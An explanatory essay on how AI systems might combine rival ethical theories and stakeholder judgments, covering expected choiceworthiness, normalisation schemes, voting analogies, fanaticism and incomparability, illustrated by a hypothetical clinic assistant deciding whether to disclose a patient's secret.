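# How AI systems combine ethical theories and stakeholder values, and how the combination fails

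## What is combined, and in which steps

Moral aggregation means turning several conflicting moral judgments into one. An artificial intelligence (AI) system needs a way to do this whenever its designers want it to consider more than one ethical theory or group of people, because it must give one answer or perform one act. Most of the ideas come from two older fields. Philosophers who work on moral uncertainty ask what people should do when they do not know which moral theory is right. Social choice theory, a field within economics and political science, studies how a group whose members want different things can reach one decision.

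Machine ethics, the branch of AI research that tries to build moral reasoning into machines, commonly started from a single theory. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) gives a practical reason for moving beyond one theory, which is that people's ethical outlooks differ and a society may reject an agent that follows only one of them. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, give another reason that would hold even if everyone accepted such an agent. Ethics is hard, thoughtful people disagree about it, and people are generally overconfident. People who say they are 98 per cent certain of something are wrong about 30 per cent of the time. Moral opinions can't be checked in the same way, but it would be odd if people were less overconfident about them.

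### Theories, credences and choiceworthiness

In this literature, a moral theory is a view that ranks or scores acts as better or worse. Utilitarianism, for example, scores an act by the well-being it produces, while duty-based (or deontological) ethics starts from obligations and prohibitions. A person can believe in each of several theories to some degree. Their credence in a theory is that degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1, and their credences over rival theories sum to 1. Real people's credences are vaguer than this, but MacAskill and colleagues hold that their argument does not depend on the exact values.

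*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) formalises the combination of ethical theories for AI agents. A theory *t* is a function that gives each available act *a* a real number *t*(*a*), its choiceworthiness, which represents how strongly the theory favours the act. A credence function *c* gives each theory a weight *c*(*t*). An aggregation rule then combines the scores and weights into one ranking of the acts.

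MacAskill and colleagues use an example to argue that a theory should have some influence on a person's choice even if that person thinks it is probably false. Jane can order foie gras or a vegetarian risotto, and would enjoy them equally. She leans towards the view that animal welfare has no moral value, but also finds some plausibility in the view that it does. The risotto is better on one of her views and worse on neither, so ordering the foie gras looks like a mistake, whichever view is true. This choice is easy because neither view favours the foie gras, but choices are hard when every option is worse on at least one theory.

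### A patient with a secret

In an invented case of this kind, a clinic's AI assistant learns that a patient is hiding an infection from a partner. It can tell the partner (Tell), press the patient to do so (Press), or stay silent (Silent). Its designers give some credence to three ethical theories: a consequentialist one, which judges acts by their results; a duty-based one; and care ethics, which judges acts by how well they respond to people's needs and sustain the relationships between them.

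First profile:

| Theory | Credence | Tell | Press | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 0.40 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Duty-based | 0.35 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Care ethics | 0.25 | 0 | 10 | 4 |

Under the consequentialist theory, the partner's health matters most, and pressing the patient helps only a little because the patient may well refuse. Under the duty-based theory, the clinic has promised to keep the patient's confidence. It still keeps that promise if it presses the patient, so Press does nearly as well as Silent. Under care ethics, it is best to persuade the patient to speak and worst to go behind the patient's back.

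Getting from this table to the assistant's behavior takes four steps. Someone has to obtain the judgments, put them on a scale, apply a rule to them, and then have the system either act on the result or train on it. Builders often merge two or three of these steps, which makes it hard to tell which one caused a bad outcome.

Obtaining judgments already involves moral choices. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, separates whose views count (standing) from how designers find out those views (measurement), and both can change the result. A review of 41 studies of how people value the future against the present found yearly discount rates from −6 per cent to infinity. Some of that spread reflects what people were valuing, such as money or health, but much of it seems to come from how they were asked. Baum also imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A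 self-driving car will speed if it learns from her behaviour, but save energy if it learns from her answers to a questionnaire. Similarly, the clinic's patients might tell a survey that partners have a right to know, but feel otherwise when the secret is their own.

### What the numbers mean

A score of 8 can carry a lot of information or very little. The least informative theories only sort acts into permissible and impermissible. Newberry and Ord (2021) include one in the dinner example in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, a view that forbids eating pork and allows the other dishes. Such views are natural enough, since right and wrong do not come in degrees, whereas good and bad do, as Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) point out in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*.

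An ordinal theory only ranks options. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of Kant's theory, on which murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need. They think it makes no sense to ask whether the gap between murder and lying is larger than the gap between lying and not helping. Any numbers in the right order therefore describe the theory equally well, so the three wrongs could be scored 3, 2, 1 or 1000, 2, 1.

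On an interval scale, the relative sizes of the gaps between scores are meaningful, but the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Read this way, the consequentialist row above puts Press three tenths of the way from Silent to Tell. Multiplying the row by 10 and adding 20 gives 120, 50, 20, which leaves Press three tenths of the way up. Choices under risk can give these gaps a meaning. If the theory rates Press equal to a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of Tell and a 70 per cent chance of Silent, then its original score of 3 is correct. This works only for theories that order gambles consistently, and many duty-based theories, which philosophers shape to fit common intuitions, may not.

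Comparable scores go one step further: a gap on one theory's scale has a definite size in the units of another's. Two forms of utilitarianism that agree about human welfare, and differ only over whether animals count, are a plausible case, because a human headache can serve as the common unit. But take a theory of rights that forbids killing one person to save fifty, and utilitarianism, which demands it. For which of them is more at stake? MacAskill and colleagues find no intuitive answer and doubt there is an obvious way to work one out. (This is comparability of *units*. Comparing *levels*, so that one act's standing on one theory is higher than another act's standing on another theory, is a separate matter, and either can hold without the other.)

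Every row in the clinic's table runs from 0 to 10, which makes the table easy to read. The shared range is not evidence that ten points under the duty-based theory weigh as much as ten under the consequentialist theory.

The second profile replaces the scores with rankings. The consequentialist theory and care ethics rank the acts as before. The duty-based theory now counts pressuring a patient as manipulation and ranks it below even a breach of confidence.

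Second profile:

| Theory | Credence | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 0.40 | Tell | Press | Silent |
| Duty-based | 0.35 | Silent | Tell | Press |
| Care ethics | 0.25 | Press | Silent | Tell |

### From a rule to behaviour

The choice of rule depends on how far the theories' scores can be compared. Maximising expected choiceworthiness, which multiplies each theory's score for an option by the credence in that theory and adds up the products, requires differences between scores to be comparable across theories. Voting rules need only each theory's ranking of the options, but Arrow's theorem shows that none of them can meet a small set of reasonable conditions all at once when there are three or more options.

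Even when the judgments are fixed, the choice of rule for combining them can decide the outcome. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) works through the example of a content moderation system that must censor or allow the photograph known as "Napalm Girl". Three facts matter: the picture shows a naked child, it is in the public domain, and it is a historical document. Censoring gets a plus on the first, a neutral mark on the second and a minus on the third. Allowing gets a minus on the first and a plus on each of the others. If the system counts pluses, allowing wins two to one. If it judges each option only by its most decisive fact, and those facts are the photograph's historical status against censoring and the child's nudity against allowing, the two options tie. The system also needs a rule for which options are permissible. If an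 option needs two pluses, only allowing qualifies. If any minus rules an option out, neither is permissible, and the system needs a fallback such as asking a human.

Baum and Slavkovik use "value aggregation" for the weighing of different considerations inside one moral outlook, and distinguish it from pooling over uncertain theories and pooling over people. Each score in the clinic's table already results from such weighing. The duty-based theory's score of 8 for Press, for example, presumably balances the patient's privacy against whatever the clinic owes the partner.

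The last step differs between systems. An agent can consult its theories each time it faces a decision, or it can learn a pattern of behaviour in advance and never consult them again. Szabo and Modgil describe a common pipeline for the second approach. Researchers collect people's choices in simulated dilemmas, such as those in the Moral Machine survey about self-driving car crashes. They then infer a reward function for each person, which scores outcomes in a way that would explain that person's choices. They merge these functions into one and train the agent on it. Knoks and Slavkovik note that such training can give morality its own reward function or mix it with the agent's other goals in one overall reward. They also say that an agent trained on human feedback, when asked why it acted as it did, can offer no real justification beyond having maximised its reward.

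Training brings a further risk, because the model's behaviour may not match the pooled judgment. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace preference training, the standard way of shaping language models with human comparisons, from people's judgments to a learned objective and then to the model's behaviour. They warn that even if the objective treats everyone's judgments properly, the resulting model may not.

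### Theories and people as voters

Moral uncertainty resembles an election closely enough that some results about one can be applied to the other. MacAskill and colleagues treat theories as voters and choiceworthiness as preference. They weight each theory by its credence, much as member states in the European Council have votes in proportion to their population. Even with these weights, the two cases differ. Social choice theorists usually assume that all voters supply the same kind of information, whereas a person may give credence both to theories that only rank options and to theories that place them on an interval scale. Voters can also misrepresent their preferences, which has no equivalent among theories.

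AI researchers often apply the same formula to groups of people. In Szabo and Modgil's paper, a credence represents the share of a population that holds a theory, so a society split evenly between two theories gives each of them 0.5. This changes what the number means, because a good argument against a theory can justify lowering one's credence in it towards zero without changing how many people hold it.

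In Szabo and Modgil's main example, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save either a stock of scarce insulin or an unconscious patient. Utilitarianism starts with a weight of 0.6 and a duty-based theory with 0.4. The robot has too little time and computing power to predict how much the insulin will matter, so Szabo and Modgil multiply utilitarianism's weight for that option by 0.1. This reduces it to 0.06, or about 0.13 once the two weights are rescaled to sum to 1. The reduction is sensible if the 0.6 measured trust in utilitarian predictions. But if it measured the share of citizens who favour utilitarianism, the robot has cut a 60 per cent majority to about 13 per cent of the vote because it couldn't make a prediction. Szabo and Modgil accept that the duty-based verdict should prevail here even against a utilitarian majority.

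A system can also weight people by the strength of their claims. The talk abstract *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* discusses John Broome's account of fairness, on which a fair procedure respects claims in proportion to their strength. In the clinic case, the partner, who may catch the infection, has a stronger claim than a hospital visitor who only has an opinion, but a poll would count them equally.

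### Estimating an answer or finding a compromise

People pool judgments for two reasons. They may think there is a right answer and hope that a group will get closer to it than one person would. Or they may think that everyone affected deserves a say, whatever the right answer is. Baum calls these the wise crowd and procedural justifications, and finds a tension between them, because claiming that a crowd gives better results requires a standard of "better" that does not come from the crowd, and the point of giving everyone a say was to avoid any such standard.

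A rule that works well for judging facts can work badly for settling conflicts between preferences. Suppose 100 doctors look at an ambiguous scan, and 60 see a fracture while 40 do not. If each doctor is right 60 per cent of the time, they err independently, and a fracture was as likely as not to begin with, the odds of a fracture are now 1.5 to the power of 20, or more than 3,000 to 1. The clinic should side with the majority. But suppose 60 of 100 patients want the assistant to warn partners and 40 want it to keep secrets, and neither group has made a factual mistake. If such questions keep coming up and the same 60 win each time, the other 40 never get what they want. A lottery that gave the smaller side a 40 per cent chance of winning might be fair here, although it would be a reckless way to read the scan.

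Newberry and Ord favour a similar lottery among moral *theories*, which shows how the aims can mix. Each theory is weighted by the degree of belief in it, as in estimation, but the lottery is meant to produce a compromise that no theory dominates.

Researchers disagree about which aim fits AI training. Halpern and colleagues describe standard methods as treating the people who judge a model's answers as interchangeable, and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites work against this view, in which disagreement can also come from ambiguous wording or real differences in values. The difficulty remains when the judges are experts. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) traces clinicians' disagreements over mental health AI to different clinical philosophies, which an average cannot reconcile. In *Artificial intelligence, values and alignment*,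 Gabriel (2020) favors compromise, arguing that the main task for theorists is to find fair principles for AI rather than to identify the true ones.

In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov (2025) examine three current methods, which are crowdsourcing, preference training and constitutional AI (where a model learns from a written list of principles). They argue that where reasonable people disagree, none of these methods gives good grounds for thinking the output correct or makes it politically legitimate.

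The clinic needs some of each. There is a correct answer to how likely the partner is to catch the infection, and asking more doctors should bring the estimate closer to it. There may also be a correct answer to whether the partner's claim to know outweighs the patient's claim to privacy, but nobody can check it against a test result, and the assistant's action affects both people.

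## Putting different theories on one scale

Maximising expected choiceworthiness, or MEC, treats the clinic's first table as something to average. Each act *a* gets the total

EC(*a*) = Σ *c*(*t*) × *t*(*a*),

where the sum runs over all the theories *t*, and the rule picks the act with the highest total. Press gets 0.40 × 3 + 0.35 × 8 + 0.25 × 10 = 6.5. Silent gets 4.5 and Tell gets 4.0, so the assistant should press the patient. Only care ethics ranks Press first, and care ethics has the lowest credence of the three. Press wins anyway because it comes a close second under the duty-based theory and last under none.

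MacAskill and colleagues defend MEC by comparing moral uncertainty with uncertainty about facts. The standard advice for factual uncertainty is expected utility theory, which says to weight the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choose the act with the highest sum. The same advice seems to hold whether people are unsure about biology or arithmetic, which suggests that it should hold for moral questions too. Probabilities make sense even for mathematical truths, which hold necessarily. For someone who hasn't worked out the thousandth digit of π, ten cents is a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if the digit is a 7. This counts against the objection that moral truths hold necessarily, if they hold at all, so it makes no sense to speak of a 40 per cent chance that consequentialism is true.

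The comparison also makes sense of moral hedging. In one of their examples, Susan is evenly split on whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. Two of her three options are permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while the remaining option is slightly wrong on both. She can be certain that this last option is wrong, and it still looks like the one a conscientious person would take. A rule that picks one theory and obeys it can never recommend it. (A theorem of John Harsanyi's gives a separate argument for weighted sums, but leaves the weights open.)

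### The missing unit

The trouble is that each theory's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Moving the zero is harmless, because it changes every act's total by the same amount. Changing the unit is not:

| Units | Tell | Press | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first written | 4.0 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Consequentialist scores doubled | 8.0 | 7.7 | 4.5 |
| Duty-based scores multiplied by five | 4.0 | 17.7 | 18.5 |

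Each act wins in one of the three lines, even though the credences are the same in all three and each theory still ranks the acts in the same order, with the gaps in the same proportions. The change in scale doesn't have to be extreme. Tell overtakes Press once the consequentialist scores are multiplied by about 1.9, and Silent overtakes Press once the duty-based scores are multiplied by about 3.9.

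Some philosophers conclude that MEC relies on comparisons between theories that don't exist. MacAskill and colleagues credit one version of the argument to Ittay Nissan-Rozen. If the numbers in a theory's row represent only how the theory ranks acts and gambles between acts, then they have no fixed unit. In that case, there is no fact about whether ten consequentialist points weigh as much as ten duty-based ones, and adding them is like averaging inches with degrees Celsius.

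### Anchoring theories to a shared judgment

Something that two theories agree about can provide a common scale for them. As Jennifer Rose Carr describes it in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, Jacob Ross's proposal is to find two options that the theories don't dispute and treat the difference in value between them as the same size on both theories. Tarsney's *Vive la Différence?* applies a related idea to Alice, who is torn between a theory on which only pleasure matters and one on which beauty matters too. Both theories value pleasure in the same way, so a unit of pleasure can serve as the common unit.

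The best evidence for such comparisons is that people make them all the time. If James finds adultery a minor wrong and Jane finds it an abomination, everyone understands how they differ. A sceptic can reply that James and Jane only place adultery at different points in a ranking of wrongs. MacAskill and colleagues answer that rankings alone would not explain why hedging seems sensible. Someone who thinks animals probably have no rights may still see good reason to avoid factory-farmed chicken, because eating it would be a serious wrong if animals do have rights.

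They also try to show that the unit is a real feature of a theory. Sophie first believes that her family's welfare matters more than that of strangers, then comes to think that everyone's welfare counts equally. She might have decided that family ties add no value, so her family matters less than she had supposed. Or she might have come to regard everybody as family, so strangers matter more. The two views rank every act and every gamble identically, so they would be a single theory if Nissan-Rozen's premise were right. But they seem different, because it would be fitting for Sophie to be disappointed by the first and not by the second. MacAskill and colleagues infer that one ranking can belong to many theories, some with higher stakes throughout than others. On their account, how two theories compare depends on which version of each deserves credence.

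That preserves the idea that theories can be compared, but it doesn't supply a number for the comparison. To find one, they recommend the usual methods of ethics, which are intuitions about cases and theoretical argument. For some pairs of theories, these methods give bad answers or none.

Total and average utilitarianism are such a pair. The goal of the first is the largest sum of well-being, and the goal of the second is the highest average per person. Brian Hedden, whom MacAskill and colleagues quote, considers a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If the current average is 1, the total rises from 6 billion to 12 billion, a gain of 6 billion, while the average falls by 0.5. The natural exchange rate equates one unit of total well-being with one unit of average well-being, so the gain is 12 billion times the loss. Under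 MEC, a person should then choose the policy unless they are more than 99.9999999916 per cent confident in average utilitarianism.

Changing the population size at which total and average utilitarianism are made to agree only changes which theory dominates. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, consider making the two theories agree about worlds with one inhabitant. Total utilitarianism then determines nearly every real choice about population. If they agree instead about worlds with 10^100 people, average utilitarianism determines nearly every one. Some philosophers, including Ord, are inclined to accept that one theory will swamp the other. Those who aren't have to explain why an exchange rate that looks so natural produces such a lopsided result.

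MacAskill and colleagues rightly point out that awkward pairs of theories show only that *some* comparisons fail. But the clinic needs an exchange rate between a theory about promises and a theory about health, which have less in common than two forms of utilitarianism do.

### Giving every theory the same spread

When there are no more shared judgments to use, the pattern of each theory's own scores might help. Ted Lockhart proposed that, in any choice, the best act should count as equally good under every theory and the worst act as equally bad. He compared this to democracy, which counts each ballot the same however strongly the voter feels. The clinic's table already fits his rule because every row runs from 0 to 10. So Press wins, and doubling a row no longer matters because the rule scales it back to 0 to 10.

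One objection is that Lockhart's rule makes every choice equally important under every theory that isn't indifferent, even though a small lie may be nearly irrelevant to a utilitarian and a grave matter to a Kantian. Normalising over all the acts a person might ever face, instead of the few available today, would allow for this difference, but equal range has another weakness because it depends only on each theory's highest and lowest scores. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors imagine someone with 99 per cent credence in a utilitarian theory, whose scores run from ten billion lives of agony up to ten billion happy lives, and 1 per cent in an absolutist theory that sorts nearly all acts into right and wrong. Under equal range, a lie on the absolutist theory is as bad as ten billion lives of agony on the utilitarian one, so she may not lie to a murderer at her door, even to save her family.

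Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance, which is the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean. In practice this means dividing each row by its standard deviation, the square root of the variance. The consequentialist row of 10, 3 and 0 has a mean of 4.33. Its squared distances from that mean are 32.1, 1.8 and 18.8, which average 17.6, and the square root of 17.6 is 4.19. The same sum for the other rows gives:

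| Theory | Standard deviation | Tell | Press | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 4.19 | 2.39 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Duty-based | 4.32 | 0 | 1.85 | 2.31 |
| Care ethics | 4.11 | 0 | 2.43 | 0.97 |
| Credence-weighted total | | 0.95 | 1.54 | 1.05 |

Press wins again, by a clear margin. As with equal range, multiplying a whole row by ten doesn't change the result, which also helps when people supply the scores and might exaggerate.

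Cotton-Barratt and colleagues base their case for variance on a principle they call "equal say", which holds that theories with equal credence should have equal influence. They plot each theory as a point in a space with one axis for every act. Theories that assign every act the same value lie on a diagonal line and have no influence. A theory's influence grows with its distance from that line, and its straight-line distance is proportional to its standard deviation. A second argument treats a theory's voting power as the amount it would gain, by its own measure, from a tiny increase in its credence. Normalising by variance equalises that gain across theories. Neither argument is conclusive. Other ways of measuring distance lead back to equal range, or to the average distance from the median, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that straight-line distance is not obviously the right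 choice.

The bigger worry is that the scores depend on which acts are listed. Suppose we add a fourth option to the clinic's table, Publish, which is to post the patient's test result on a public website. Publish scores −1 under the consequentialist theory, because it would warn the partner but frighten other patients away from testing. It scores −20 under both the duty-based theory and care ethics. It is last under every theory, and nobody would choose it. But adding it raises the duty-based row's standard deviation from 4.32 to 11.86 and the care row's from 4.11 to 11.26, while the consequentialist row's hardly changes. Dividing by these larger standard deviations makes the duty-based and care rows count for much less. Tell now gets 0.93, Press 0.74 and Silent 0.38.

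So the assistant breaches the patient's confidence because someone listed an even worse breach. Equal range produces the same switch, but MEC with a fixed exchange rate doesn't, because the totals for Tell, Press and Silent don't change.

Tarsney gives a starker case, with a million options and ten theories that only rank them. Under all ten, only the first hundred options are worth considering. Nine theories rank the rejected options in fine detail, and the tenth ranks them all equally. After the rankings are converted to points and normalised by variance, the tenth theory determines which of the first hundred options is chosen, even at 1 per cent credence.

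Normalising over only the available acts can also make an agent's choices cyclic, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every method of this statistical kind has this defect. When only two acts are available, the result depends only on which act each theory prefers, so the agent picks the act favoured by theories with more total credence. Suppose one theory, with credence 0.4, ranks C above B above A. A second, with credence 0.3, ranks A above C above B, and a third, also with credence 0.3, ranks B above A above C. The agent then picks B over A with 0.7 of its credence, C over B with 0.7, and A over C with 0.6.

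Their remedy is to normalise once, over all the choices the agent could ever face, weighting each by how likely the agent considered it before learning anything about the world. Publish would then have a tiny, permanent effect instead of a sudden one. But nobody can write down all those choices or their probabilities, and Tarsney adds that the variance over such a list may not exist. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that they are describing what makes a choice correct, not a procedure for making it. That may answer the objection philosophically, but the clinic's programmers still need a procedure.

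Leicht (2023), in *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness*, says that a good rule should respond when more is at stake on one theory than on another, yet should also stop a theory from dominating merely because its claims are dramatic. Leicht proposes giving every theory the same number of points to distribute across the acts. Press also wins under this rule on the clinic's first profile. But the rule depends on where a theory's zero lies, and an interval scale has no fixed zero. Adding 100 to every duty-based and care-ethics score leaves the gaps between acts unchanged under each theory, but it makes the acts' shares almost equal within each of those two rows, and Tell wins.

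Another problem with all these methods is that they use only the pattern of the scores and ignore what the scores represent. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, the two forms of utilitarianism that differ only over whether animals count both give a world of 100 people a score of 100. Adding 800 animals leaves the first score at 100 and raises the second to 500. Equal range rescales that 500 to 100, which reduces the value of the same 100 people to 20 on the theory that counts animals, even though the two theories agree on the people's value. Equal variance distorts the comparison in a similar way. MacAskill and colleagues therefore reserve variance for theories that have no real comparison between them.

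### One person's yardstick

In a constructivist approach, which Leicht credits to Stefan Riedener, comparisons between theories come from careful deliberation by the person who is uncertain, not from a common scale inside the theories. This deliberation must follow norms of good reasoning, such as not changing one's moral beliefs more than the arguments require.

*Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison* (Aboodi, 2022) does not defend that approach, but it works through a case that shows how deliberation can supply a unit. Inti wants to eat a fish. Part of her thinks that animal suffering is negligible beside human concerns, and part of her finds that thought prejudiced. She first supposes that the thought is correct, and scores a morally neutral act 0, eating the fish 1, and going without it −1. Then, keeping the same unit, she supposes that the thought is mistaken. Going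 without is just as frustrating as before, so it stays at −1, but eating the fish now gets −6. She gives the two views equal credence, so eating has an expected score of −2.5 and going without has −1, and she decides not to eat the fish.

Inti's exchange rate is no mystery because she made both rows herself on the same scale. Aboodi contrasts her with a man who can't decide between two philosophers, W. D. Ross and Peter Singer. The man finds that each philosopher has left behind a scoring function, but he has no reason to think the two functions share a unit, and he can't find out by introspection.

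In the clinic example, adding up the three rows makes sense for an ethicist who filled them all in using a single unit. It doesn't make sense if the designers asked a utilitarian, a Kantian and a care ethicist to fill in one row each, even if the resulting table looks the same. The weakness of constructed comparisons is that they depend on the builder's beliefs. Two equally careful people could construct different rates from the same three theories, and the patient and the partner might reasonably ask why either person's rate should bind them.

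Carr has argued in earlier work that the problem goes away if people stop thinking about theories and instead divide their credence among hypotheses about how choiceworthy each act is. Aboodi replies that this only moves the problem, because the hypotheses also need a common unit, which the man torn between Ross and Singer still lacks.

### Refusing to compare

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman think that theories can't be compared, and that people should act on whichever theory they find most credible. In the clinic case, that is the consequentialist theory, so the assistant should tell the partner. This approach needs no exchange rate between theories, which is an advantage given the problems with the other proposals.

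Following the favourite theory does require a way of counting theories. Suppose the designers notice that their consequentialism is really two theories, which disagree about some distant question but not about this patient, and give each 0.20. The duty-based theory, at 0.35, becomes the favourite and the assistant stays silent, even though nobody has changed their mind about anything relevant to the case.

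Gustafsson and Torpman propose treating two theories as one if the person is certain never to face a choice on which they differ. That removes the arbitrariness but creates a serious problem, because it divides most people's credence into very small shares. MacAskill and colleagues describe Tracy, who is 98 per cent sure that benefits to the worse-off matter more, but isn't sure how much more. She gives 1 per cent credence to each of 98 versions of that idea and 2 per cent to utilitarianism. Utilitarianism is therefore her favourite theory, and she must follow it even when the other 98 all favour a different act.

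A better rule for someone who refuses to compare theories is to choose the act most likely to be permissible. This handles Tracy's case, but it still can't recommend Susan's hedge or account for how wrong an act would be. In the clinic case, it selects Tell, which has a 0.40 probability of being permissible, even though theories with a combined credence of 0.60 rank Tell last.

### Theories that only rank or permit

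Even a perfect exchange rate between theories' scores doesn't help with a theory that doesn't assign scores. Carr calls this the "hard problem" of comparison. She expects philosophers to solve the "easy problem" of finding a common unit.

One response is to doubt that any credible moral theory only ranks options. Carr considers three choices: giving $5,000 to charity, giving $4,999, or bombing a school. A ranking-only theory could put these in the right order, but it couldn't imply that the second is a little worse than the first and the third *much* worse, which she finds absurd. Carr suspects that most supposedly ranking-only theories include some information about the size of such differences, just not precise numbers. She represents such a theory with a set of scoring functions, so that an act's score is a range, just as Chile's latitude is a range.

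Giving each theory a range of scores does not settle how to combine the theories. Each range covers many precise ways of assigning scores, and the result can depend on which version of one theory is paired with which version of another. In one of Carr's small examples, two pairings give different answers about whether an act is acceptable, and nothing in either theory favours one pairing. Allowing every possible pairing avoids the arbitrary choice, but it loses real connections between theories, such as the fact that an act definitely scores higher on one theory than on another.

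Tarsney argues that ethical theories vary in structure far more than philosophers usually allow for. Some only classify actions as permitted or forbidden. Others include several kinds of value, one of which takes absolute priority. Common-sense morality seems to mix precise comparisons, vague ones and near-absolute bans. He examines three ways to combine such theories. *Enrichment* adds numbers to the theories that lack them. *Depletion* discards any information that some theories don't supply. A *two-stage* procedure first combines the theories that share a structure, using the best rule for that structure, and then combines the results using only what all the theories have in common.

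The choice between them can decide a case. Suppose the clinic's duty-based theory permits Press and Silent, forbids Tell, and adds nothing more. The other two theories keep their scores in a common unit, and for depletion each permits only its highest-scoring act.

| Approach | Tell | Press | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment (10 if permitted, 0 if not) | 4.0 | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| Depletion (credence that the act is permissible) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
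| Two-stage | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The two-stage procedure first compares Tell and Press using only the consequentialist theory and care ethics. Tell wins 4.0 to 3.7, so the two theories' combined credence of 0.65 goes to Tell.

Tarsney objects that enrichment adds made-up information, since nothing in a theory of permissions justifies the 10 in the table. He also objects that depletion ignores obvious reasons, and gives the example of Alice. She has 0.49 credence in a theory that values only pleasure, 0.49 in one that values both pleasure and beauty, and 0.02 in one that only ranks options. One option is better by 100 points on the theory that values both, and the other is better by 1 point on the theory that values only pleasure. The second option also ranks higher on the third theory. Under depletion, the second option therefore wins by 0.51 to 0.49, and Alice has to give up 100 points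 on one theory to gain 1 on another.

Tarsney settles on the two-stage procedure as the least bad of the three. The clinic example shows one drawback, since a lead of 0.3 points at the first stage became a solid block of 0.65 at the second. The procedure can also give perverse results when credences change. In a case Tarsney takes from MacAskill, someone gives 4/9 of their credence to a theory that only ranks options and puts option 1 first. The rest goes to two theories with comparable scores, one with 2/9 that favours option 1 and one with 3/9 that favours option 3. Combined, these two favour option 3, and it wins because they hold 5/9 between them. If the person then abandons the theory with 2/9 and scales up the other two in proportion, the ranking theory has 4/7 and option 1 wins. Option 1 therefore wins because the person abandoned a theory that supported it. Tarsney replies that enrichment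 and depletion produce similar reversals once a person is unsure about facts as well as values, so the problem is not a reason to reject the two-stage procedure alone.

### Fanaticism

MEC has a further problem that a correct exchange rate would not fix and might well make worse. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is 99 per cent sure of utilitarianism, which scores saving the ten at 10 points and the lie at minus 0.01. His other 1 per cent of credence is in an absolutist view that never permits lying, whatever the consequences. If "never" means a score of minus infinity, then 1 per cent of it is still minus infinity, and under MEC Doug must let the ten people die. The result would be the same if his credence in absolutism were one in a trillion. Philosophers use the term fanaticism for cases like this, where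 a theory with very little credence decides the choice because its stakes are so large. A finite score could have the same effect in practice, for example on a view that only a benefit as great as saving 10 to the power of 100 lives could justify a lie.

Jacob Ross, who first raised the problem, suggested that Doug might have to accept the conclusion, or that he was irrational to give absolutism any real credence. MacAskill and colleagues reject both ideas. If Doug gave absolutism zero credence, no evidence could change his mind, but it surely should count for something if all the thoughtful people he knew came to accept absolutism. He can't accept the conclusion either, because it isn't stable. He should also have some tiny credence in a view that absolutely forbids letting ten people die, so not lying gets minus infinity as well. When every option has some chance of being infinitely wrong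 and some chance of being infinitely right, the sums are undefined and MEC yields no recommendation. Designers who enter each of their absolute prohibitions as minus infinity can expect the same problem when two prohibitions conflict.

Their main reply is that the problem isn't special to morality. A small chance of an infinitely good heaven causes the same problem for ordinary expected utility theory, and whatever solves one problem should solve the other. This is probably right, but it doesn't help much, since they also admit that nobody has a fully satisfactory solution. The standard attempt is to put upper and lower limits on how good or bad things can be, but this makes present choices depend oddly on facts about the past and implies bizarre choices for anyone close to a limit.

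MacAskill and colleagues offer two more specific replies. Perhaps absolutism only ranks acts, placing every lie below every permissible act without saying how far below. It then has no infinite score to contribute. Or perhaps people have chosen the wrong point of agreement for comparing the theories. Doug's case assumes that utilitarianism and absolutism agree on the value of saving a life. If they agree instead on how bad a lie is, then saving a life is almost worthless on the absolutist view and enormously valuable on the utilitarian one, and Doug should lie. MacAskill and colleagues find this second comparison less natural, but they think Doug should give it some credence. By their calculation, he should lie as long as that credence is at least 1/99 of his credence in absolutism.

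Variance normalisation would be a blunter way to limit the influence of fanatical theories in the clinic example. If a theory with 0.01 credence assigns minus one million to Tell and 0 to the other acts, it lowers Tell's score by 10,000 points under plain MEC. Once the designers have equalised the variances, it lowers the score by about 0.02, and would do the same if the million were a trillion. This helps if the million exaggerates the stakes, but if the stakes on that theory really are so high, the method discards the size of the most important number in the table.

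### Incomparability that spreads

Some theories leave certain options unranked. MacAskill and colleagues borrow an example from Joseph Raz, about a person who could become either a clarinettist or a philosopher. An outstanding career in music may be better than a mediocre one in philosophy, while an excellent career in one is neither better than, worse than nor equal to an excellent career in the other. They call this mild incomparability because some trade-offs remain possible, whereas radical incomparability allows none. The worry is that if a theory with a credence of even 0.01 assigns no score, the weighted sum is undefined, and so is the expected choiceworthiness of almost every act.

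Carr's ranges suggest a reply for the mild cases. Suppose the clinic gives 0.01 credence to a theory on which Press could be anywhere from 10 points worse than Silent to 10 points better, and scales down its other credences to make room. Press's lead over Silent, which was 2.0 points, is now somewhere between 1.88 and 2.08. The incomparability has spread, but it moves the lead by at most 0.1 points either side of 1.98.

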